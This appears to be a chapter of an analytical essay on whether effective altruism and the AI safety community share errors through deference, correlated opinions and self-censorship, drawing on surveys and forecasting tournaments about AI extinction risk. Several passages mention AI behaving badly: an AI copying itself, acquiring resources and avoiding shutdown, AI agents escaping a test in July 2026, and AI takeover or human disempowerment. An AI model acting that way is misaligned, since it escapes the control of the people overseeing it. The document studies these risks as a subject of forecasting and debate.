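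Attendees were still worried about AI despite the low score. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent. Some may have thought that work on AI takeover already had a large enough share, while others may have read the question differently. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, recommended that they read memos by some of its most prominent supporters, and then polled those same guests. He guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many guests had probably formed their views beforehand, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

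## How a small community can come to share errors

The critic of the 2026 summit suspected that the guests agreed with one another because the organisers had picked people who already agreed. Outsiders often say something similar about effective altruism as a whole, usually calling it groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in the early 1970s, when he tried to explain how intelligent, well-informed people in Washington had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

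### Janis's theory and its tests

Janis developed the theory of groupthink by comparing several decisions that ended badly, including the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. As Turner and Pratkanis (1998) summarise the theory in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, groupthink is most likely in a close-knit group that has little contact with outside experts, considers few alternatives and has a leader who pushes a preferred plan. Stress and little hope of finding a better plan also make it more likely. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, explain away warnings and assume they are morally right.

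Some of what Janis described resembles the AI safety community, whose members are often close friends and believe that a catastrophe may be near. But the officials he studied overlooked dangers, while critics accuse AI safety researchers of exaggerating one.

The theory has also done poorly in tests. By 1998 researchers had published fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it. In laboratory experiments, making a group more cohesive had little effect, and few experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause. Aldag and Fuller objected that people had generalised widely from a small set of cases. Rose (2011) found in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. Turner and Pratkanis suggest, with some amusement, that pressure to agree may have helped make the theory so popular.

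Studies of historical cases are more useful. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis of ten government decisions in which the pressure to agree was strongly linked to faulty structures and procedures, but only weakly to cohesiveness. Another study examined the trial of the car maker John DeLorean. Although most of Janis's conditions for groupthink were present, the jury avoided it, apparently by working methodically. If these studies are right, how AI safety researchers check their work matters more than the fact that they share houses and date one another, which journalists often mention.

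Even without groupthink in Janis's sense, honest people can come to share a mistake by copying one another, learning from the same sources, keeping quiet about their doubts, or publishing without outside review.

### Copying the people who came first

Deference means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without checking the reasons. Everyone does this because nobody has time to check everything. It usually makes a person more accurate, but it can still make a group less accurate than it could have been.

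*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model to explain how a group can come to share an error. People choose one after another between two options, only one of which is right, and both are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person has a private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Suppose the clues are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone reasons perfectly and wants only to be right.

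The first person follows her clue, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume he follows his own clue. When the first two people make the same choice, the third knows of two clues in its favour, so she should copy them even if her own clue points the other way. The fourth person then learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was, and this pattern is called an information cascade.

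The chance that the first two clues are both right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If one is right and the other wrong, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 9 / (49 + 9), or about 15.5 per cent. On average, only the first three or four people reveal anything about their clues, even if thousands follow.

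The result depends on how people break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model they toss a coin, which makes each choice a less reliable guide to the clue behind it and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7 per cent. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) puts this chance at one in five for clues that are right two thirds of the time, which is the result if people break ties by following their own clue.

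| How the group decides, with clues that are right 70 per cent of the time | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| One person follows her own clue | 30% |
| People choose in turn and break ties by coin toss | 24.7% |
| People choose in turn and break ties by their own clue | 15.5% |
| Majority vote of 5 independent people | 16.3% |
| Majority vote of 21 independent people | 2.6% |
| Majority vote of 101 independent people | about 1 in 77,000 |

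A cascade of a thousand people is therefore only slightly more reliable than a vote of five. Each person still has good reason to follow the crowd, because anyone who relied only on their own information would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But when later people follow the crowd, they don't reveal what they know, so the group can't use that information.

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent about five years around effective altruism, said in 2020 that members treated certain leaders as their intellectual superiors without checking whether they were, and trusted that the leaders' private documents justified the movement's priorities. She put much of the blame on "value alignment", a quality that effective altruist organisations looked for in recruits but rarely defined. As far as she could tell, it meant sharing the movement's general outlook. Hiring people who share an outlook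 saves a lot of arguing, but it leaves fewer people who would notice a mistake.

Cremer admitted that she relied mostly on her own impressions. Some of her evidence was thin, such as the admiring questions people asked MacAskill in an online discussion. One reader replied that these were just ordinary politeness.

People on the EA Forum have raised a related worry that beginners in an AI safety reading group may skim the texts, go along with whoever is leading the discussion, and learn the conclusion but not the argument. An organiser who wants to bring people into the field has little reason to stop them. But someone can do useful work on making models reliable without a considered view on whether AI will kill everyone. Effective altruists are also selective about whom they defer to. In the 2022 survey, twice as many rejected deferring to mainstream experts on most topics as accepted it.

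The cascade model overstates the movement's risk of shared error in one respect, because effective altruists write down their reasons at length and readers of the forum see much more than other people's choices. In the model, if people can see one another's clues as well as their choices, the group eventually finds the right answer. The risk is greater where only the choices are visible. Someone who sees three friends she admires take jobs in AI safety may count this as three pieces of evidence, although two of them may have copied the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. A grantmaker could easily reject a good applicant in the same way after hearing that other funders had turned the applicant down.

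Real communities also contain stubborn people with strong evidence. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades do not form if private clues can be arbitrarily strong, because someone eventually has enough evidence to ignore the crowd. It also cites work showing that a few people who overestimate their own judgment, of whom effective altruism has always had plenty, can protect everyone else.

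### A hundred opinions that count as three

People who have never met can make the same mistake if they have read the same book. *Making better decisions in groups* explains that errors become correlated either because people start with similar experience and evidence or because they adjust their views to one another's in discussion. Either way, pooling their opinions does less to correct the errors.

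Suppose *n* people each estimate a quantity, such as the year in which AI will match human abilities, and someone averages their answers. If all of them are equally reliable and the errors of any two have the same correlation *r*, the average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of fully independent people:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only as accurate as the average of about 3.3 independent people (100 / 30.7). Its typical error is more than half as large as a single person's, compared with one tenth as large if the 100 people were independent.

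Adding more people from the same community helps little. Ten people with the same correlation count as 2.7 independent people, and no number of them can count as more than 1 / 0.3, or 3.3. Ten people from each of two communities with unrelated errors would count as 5.4. Twenty people from two such communities would therefore be worth more than a million from one, provided both groups were equally well informed. This condition matters because an outsider who knows nothing about AI makes independent errors but also larger ones.

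Nobody has measured *r* for effective altruists' opinions about AI, and 0.3 is only an example. Cremer offered some indirect evidence. In her experience, members read the same blogs, listened to the same long podcasts and used the same phrases. She also noted that 81 per cent of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, compared with 23 per cent of philosophers, favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. She acknowledged that effective altruists might be right to favour it. The figure is also a poor guide to *r*, because two people can share a moral theory and still make different mistakes about AI.

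Agreement alone does not reveal the correlation either, because the formula concerns shared errors, and people also agree when the evidence is good. But the formula does mean that anyone impressed by how many AI safety researchers expect a catastrophe should ask how independently they reached that opinion.

### The price of disagreeing

At the end of 2021, Cremer and Luke Kemp, then early-career researchers in the community, published a paper criticising the study of existential risk. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, built contested values into what looked like neutral analysis, and that the field relied too heavily on a narrow set of ideas. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a forum post named after the paper, they described their trouble publishing it. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer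 and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they were likely to be sceptical.

Many reviewers were helpful and fair. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that other members of the community had thanked them privately for writing what those members would not dare to write.

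One grantmaker replied that this kind of criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions, and someone from Open Philanthropy added that whoever had warned against it did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds said it was interested in paying for critiques of ideas popular in the movement. MacAskill, who had only had time to skim the paper, said he was sorry about what its authors had gone through and offered to help fund critical work.

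These replies have merit, but they do not fully answer the complaint. A researcher who believes that criticism will lose her a grant will keep quiet whether or not that belief is true, and in a field with few large funders she has more to lose by testing it. A funder's public promise not to penalize critics helps, but it cannot bind a hiring manager or a former mentor.

Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. One complained that it covered too much, often made claims without arguing for them, and ignored obvious replies, such as the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. This reader thought that a field that punishes criticism of its main ideas is in terrible shape, but that a funder is entitled to stop paying someone who keeps making bad arguments. Another reader doubted that funders could reliably distinguish bad arguments from ones they disagree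 with. Someone who accepts the standard view will probably underrate arguments against it, and may sincerely mistake disagreement for poor work.

It is very hard to tell how much criticism goes unwritten. In a later discussion, a defender of the movement asked for examples of serious critics, other than Cremer and Kemp, who had suffered for their opinions. His opponents answered that there would be few examples because frightened people do not publish. That is true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone were frightened. An anonymous survey of whether members had held back a criticism in the past year, and why, would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

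### What members think other members think

If doubters keep quiet, everyone will overestimate how much the others agree. A group can even adopt a plan that hardly any of its members want, because each assumes that the rest do. AE Studio's 2024 survey is the best evidence that effective altruists misjudge one another in this way. It asked respondents whether they agreed with various statements, and then how they thought the community would respond.

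*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about a quarter of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus, and about as many thought the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good. Respondents expected more than 40 per cent of the community to agree with each statement. They also overestimated how highly other members rated AI as a cause. AE Studio noticed that the distribution of funding was closer to these predictions than to members' own opinions. Perhaps people had looked at where the money went and assumed that most members approved.

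Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much the community valued high intelligence. This fits Cremer's observation that members hesitate to question a leader's decision in case they look too slow to understand it. Some members may be trying to meet a standard that few of their colleagues hold. The alignment researchers in the companion survey also misjudged one another. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did.

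Rethink Priorities disputed AE Studio's conclusion that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. It pointed to its own, much larger surveys, in which AI scores higher, especially among the most involved members. It also questioned AE Studio's choice to ask how "promising" each cause was, since that wording could favour a young cause and respondents could call every cause promising. Someone might also give most of their money to AI safety and still not want the movement to have a single main focus. AE Studio replied that its respondents were all active members, who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and that the two organisations had asked different questions.

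Rethink Priorities has the better evidence on what effective altruists believe. Its objections do less to weaken AE Studio's finding about how people predict others' views, because AE Studio used the same wording to ask for people's own opinions and for their guesses about others. Because the survey excluded technical alignment researchers, members probably overestimate their colleagues' longtermism by less than AE Studio's figures suggest.

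### Publishing on LessWrong

A shared mistake can last for years if nobody outside the group looks for it. In most sciences, journal referees do some of that checking, but many AI safety researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

Transformer reports that researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, three reasons for not using the usual academic outlets. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse when even the fastest conferences take about three months and a researcher expects dangerous AI within a few years. The first reason is more worrying, since researchers who give it are assuming that nobody else would have anything useful to say.

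Academic peer review in computer science is a weak standard. Overworked referees have begun using ChatGPT to review papers, and one of the main conferences has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers online before peer review. A good post on LessWrong can get detailed comments much sooner than a conference returns reviews.

The formula for correlated errors allows a rough comparison of forum review and academic peer review. If ten forum readers check an argument and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 2.7 independent reviewers, which is better than a conference's two unconnected referees. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.8. Forum review may therefore be as good as academic review on questions where readers differ, such as whether a proof works, but it is likely to be much worse on assumptions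 that nearly all the readers share. Critics have complained that a small group of like-minded authors over-interprets signs of scheming in AI models.

LessWrong's reputation makes shared errors harder to correct. Krueger wrote that some claims made there had led established academics to regard its users as very confident and very ignorant. Academics who think this are unlikely to check a post for mistakes, so the community loses some of the critics it most needs.

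Formal publication does not guarantee an independent check either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28 per cent. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that alignment research is worse than the rest of machine learning, where independent replication may be just as rare.

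### Prizes, forecasts and basic assumptions

Effective altruists can reasonably reply that few movements invite so much criticism. Anyone can post on their forum. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* cites a $100,000 incentive for criticizing effective altruism and its priorities, and argues that good-faith critics who accept the movement's aims are usually received very positively. LessWrong's readers responded similarly to Karnofsky's 2012 critique.

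A movement can more easily welcome someone who shows it how to do more good by its own standards than someone who rejects those standards. Cremer thought minor disputes could even do harm by reassuring members that their community was good at finding its mistakes. A prize for criticism has a similar limitation, because its sponsors choose the judges, who are likely to favour criticism they can imagine acting on.

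Critics of the basic assumptions, such as Thorstad, publish their arguments, but it is less clear that these arguments affect decisions. The size of an essay prize is little evidence either way. Knowing whether any winning essay had led a funder to change its grants would be more informative.

Public forecasts are a different sort of check, because a forecast with a date can be publicly proven wrong. They work well for questions such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next December. They work badly for the chance of human extinction by 2100, since nobody can score the answer in time to learn from it, and they don't apply to the question of how much future people matter. Forecasters who see the current average before they answer may also start a small cascade of their own.

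Some remedies take little effort. If 21 people in the earlier example wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, and the rest of the group followed their majority, the chance of error would fall from 15.5 to 2.6 per cent. Meeting organisers could do this with a sheet of paper. Reading groups could ask members to argue both for and against the text, and to say where they are confused.

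Cremer and Kemp proposed larger changes: breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, paying for critical work, bringing in more academic fields and giving ordinary members some control over grants. These measures would do more to make it safer to disagree, though giving members control over grants could backfire, since members who defer to the same leaders would probably vote for the same grants.

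### A code for safety research

As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, which a journal, funder or laboratory would use to score how well a paper documents and tests its claims. One principle requires independent verification. Another is that researchers should keep a structured record of what they are unsure of, which hardly any of the papers he audited included. Because full publication could sometimes reveal dangerous information or commercial secrets, the code has four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputed cases.

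The code could help most with weak outside review. Researchers can ignore a forum comment without consequence, whereas a funder could refuse to rely on a result until another team had reproduced it. Replication would also reduce correlated errors if the second team came from a different background. So far the evidence for the code is slight. In a trial on eight papers, the scoring was fairly consistent (the agreement statistic was 0.79, where 1 is perfect), but this does not show that papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie also recognises that the first laboratory to adopt the code would bear the burden while its competitors published faster.

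The code is much less likely to expose a mistake in the community's basic outlook. Navaie starts from the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he wants researchers to treat every claim that a system is safe as false. That rule is sensible for aircraft and may be for AI, but it guards mainly against false reassurance. If effective altruists share an error, they could just as well be overestimating the danger. Independent replication would reveal that an alarming experiment did not hold up, but it would not show whether the danger deserved half of a funder's budget.

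## Tests of whether shared membership distorts judgment

One way to test whether effective altruists exaggerate the danger from AI is to put their arguments to careful people outside the movement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict the future, came close to doing this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It offered money to experts on several threats to humanity and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, for persuading one another. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and good arguments on either side should have narrowed the gap, but neither group changed its estimates much.

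### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the later stages, in which the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate, and finally showed everyone what the other teams had written. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round.

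It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about extinction. The organisers set aside prizes for questions that could be settled in 2024 and 2030, and rewarded arguments that teammates found useful. On the distant questions, they paid participants for correctly guessing what superforecasters and experts would say. The headline estimates come from a separate, unpaid question that asked people for their own opinion.

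In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
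| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the two groups were furthest apart on AI. That is true in percentage points, but as a ratio, the gap on extinction from AI is about the same as the gap on extinction from nuclear war. This counts against attributing the whole AI gap to effective altruism, because effective altruists tend to think nuclear war is far less likely than AI to cause human extinction. Toby Ord put the existential risk over a century at 0.1 per cent from nuclear war and 10 per cent from AI. The tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at more than five times his figure, while its AI experts put the risk from AI at less than a third of his. Experts may be pessimistic about their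 own field because they know more about it, or because pessimistic people choose to study disasters.

### Effective altruists among the experts

About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. A difference that large could easily affect the results.

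The most useful comparison would be between experts who had attended a meetup and experts who had not. The headline medians combine the two groups and are consistent with almost any result. Suppose the 42 per cent figure also applied to the AI experts, so that 42 out of 100 had attended. About 50 of the 100 gave an estimate of 3 per cent or more. If those 50 included all 42 attendees, only eight of the 58 non-attendees did so, or about one in seven, and the non-attendees' median could have been far below 3 per cent. The experts' median would then largely reflect the movement's opinion. If attendance made no difference, half of the non-attendees would have given 3 per cent or more, and the movement would have had no visible effect on the median.

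Recruitment could have biased the sample in other ways. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample. They were drawn from some 500 applicants whom the organisers reached through laboratories, think tanks and their own contacts. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both absences would make the two groups' views look closer than they are. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts matter little for the headline numbers but a good deal for measuring how many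 people changed their minds.

The debate was uneven. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he had noticed nobody on his teams with real expertise in machine learning. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and many of his fellow superforecasters assumed that recent progress in AI was hype. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent, but others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

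The best evidence of distorted judgment is in the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and his co-authors think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result would come in to prove them wrong.

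The first of these patterns has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it far exceeds human abilities would sincerely predict an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2080. The second pattern is harder to explain away, especially as AE Studio later found effective altruists making a similar mistake about one another. Still, misjudging what other people think about AI is a different error from misjudging AI. Participants who were good at guessing others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This seems to favour the superforecasters, but most people in the tournament gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate who assumed others agreed would have guessed well.

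All these estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public a similar question, their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rarer events. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but the organisers had not tested this. One reader noticed that four of the seven earlier estimates listed in the background material on AI risk were exactly 5 per cent.

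Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read, gave an unusually frank account of his reaction in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, far above either group. He rejected several convenient excuses for dismissing the forecasts, such as bad incentives and stupid forecasters, and lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 per cent. He went no lower, mainly because McCluskey's account had convinced him that the sceptics' arguments were poor. McCluskey already shared much of Alexander's concern, so his account was not the most independent evidence available. But Alexander published both estimates and his reasons, so other people can see where he might have gone wrong.

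The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely still considered work on AI risk a better use of the next dollar than work on nuclear war or pandemics. An effective altruist could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimates and keep working on AI, though the case for spending half of a large foundation's budget on catastrophic risks would be weaker.

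### The 2023 follow-up

A common objection to the tournament was that the two groups would have agreed more if they had argued properly. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and much more supervision. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent, and nine of the eleven were superforecasters. For the other side they sought people who put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They started with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked among AI safety researchers and at organisations such as Rethink Priorities.

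The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history. Moderators ran about 35 video calls, each an hour long, in which a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. The groups' final estimates did not overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with it, since three of the six credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after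 the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding, since people could state the other side's case well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants and staff proposed about 250 events that might settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this happened would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

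The gain is so small because the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1 per cent chance by 2030. They said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If their numbers are consistent, the estimate would fall only to about 0.09 per cent if nobody found such a model.

Both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work (90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned). They disagreed mainly about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. Several people in the sceptical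 group disliked being called sceptics, and one said that a 1 per cent risk was high.

The two groups' forecasts rested on different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with many steps. Effective altruists' training in philosophy and expected value may encourage the second habit, but it could also attract people who already have it. Eight weeks of debate could not distinguish between these explanations.

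Participants in both groups said that one of the most informative events for them would be their own peers changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence. But it can also lead to groupthink, with a mistaken view spreading from one peer to the next. This applies equally to the sceptics, many of whom belong to a circle of superforecasters with its own online forum, so the study compared one close community with another.

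The design was a weak test of the effect of membership because nearly all the worried participants came through effective altruism's contacts or organisations close to it. A better study would add a third group who are equally worried about AI but have no link with the movement. If their reasoning and estimates matched those of the effective altruists, shared membership would be a poor explanation for the worry about AI.

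Part of the gap could also come from people picturing different disasters. In the discussion of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained that some of the arguments concerned only whether AI would kill everyone. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. But differing definitions probably don't explain most of the gap, because when participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32 and 1 per cent.

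### Who has been right so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions were known. Nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group gave to what happened.

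| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and experts expected $65 million, but according to a leak that Alexander cites, GPT-4 had already cost $63 million by early 2023. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate looks very hard to defend given how fast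 AI has advanced since.

Later events have therefore supported McCluskey's complaint that his colleagues mistook progress for hype. People who spent their time on LessWrong had recognized progress that skilled generalists missed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community only repeats its own fantasies.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. The climate experts, who were different people from the AI experts, did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real price was $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with a factor of 32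 for the superforecasters. People who expect technology to move fast will do well on questions about AI and badly on questions about hydrogen, so four questions about AI can't show whether the AI experts had real insight or were just optimistic about technology in general.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is some reason to rely on the tournament's medians.

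Most importantly for the argument about extinction, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had no clear relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk. Some forecasters with excellent records do give high estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, provided that no other catastrophe came first. One reader of the tournament's results cited Samotsvety as a counterexample, but admitted that such forecasters' ties to the community make the comparison hard to interpret.

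### From good forecasts to extinction

Being right about AI progress is of limited help in settling the dispute, because the groups disagree mostly about what powerful AI would do. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, its probability is the chance that such AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. In the follow-up, the concerned group's median forecasts were 20 per cent for catastrophe and 88 per cent for the arrival of such AI, which implies about a 23 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The sceptics' medians were 0.12 per cent and 90 per cent, which implies about 0.13 per cent. (Dividing one median by another is only approximate.) If such AI appeared tomorrow, the concerned group's estimate would rise from 20 to 23 per cent and the sceptics' from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent, so they would still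 differ by a factor of well over a hundred.

The early arrival of artificial general intelligence might do more to change the sceptics' minds, since it would leave less time to make AI safe. The tournament's organisers tested this by asking superforecasters to suppose that such AI exists by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose to 1 per cent, a large proportional increase but still a third of what the AI experts estimated without that assumption. Superforecasters who now admit they were wrong about the speed of AI can therefore keep most of their optimism without contradicting themselves.

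Waiting until 2100 will hardly show whose judgment was distorted either, because the tournament's estimates of extinction risk were so low. Someone might start out thinking that the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be the right estimate. The experts gave humanity a 97 per cent chance of surviving and the superforecasters 99.62, so if humanity survives, her confidence in the experts should fall only from 50 per cent to 49.3. Survival would count much more heavily against someone who had put the risk at 90 per cent.

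Evidence about the intermediate steps could be more useful, and some has arrived. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The escape of OpenAI's experimental agents in July 2026 does not meet the condition in the follow-up's question about METR, because breaking out of a test does not show that agents can survive and gather resources without help. But it is closer to what the concerned group feared than to the slow and manageable change that many sceptics expected. Asking the same eleven sceptics for new estimates would be easy and very informative.

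### Researchers outside the community

If concern about extinction came only from effective altruists' influence on one another, machine learning researchers in general should hardly share it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the largest survey of them, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent.

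The gap between those two figures shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5 per cent or less, so that half contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent, which is higher than the median estimate among the concerned participants in the follow-up. Since effective altruists are rare among machine learning researchers, a substantial minority of the field seems to have reached alarming estimates without belonging to the movement.

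These answers deserve less weight than the size of the survey suggests. Many researchers declined to take part (only 17 per cent responded to the previous edition, in 2022), and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Few respondents can have spent 80 hours on the question. Disempowerment also covers much more than extinction, so the survey's 5 per cent is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent.

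The other survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Audience members answered a slightly altered version of the same question before a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. AI had advanced in the meantime and the wording differed, but people who choose to attend an event on this subject are hardly typical.

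*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Safety researchers may take this as evidence that the arguments convince people who learn them. Critics may answer that people who aren't worried don't bother to learn them. The survey can't show which explanation is right. About one in ten of the people invited responded, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship, so the sample is itself affected by self-selection.

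The views of some of the most eminent converts are easier to interpret, because peer pressure within effective altruism is a poor explanation for them. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among many leading scientists who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The two had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Both were well known in their field before effective altruism existed, and neither needed the movement's approval to get a job.

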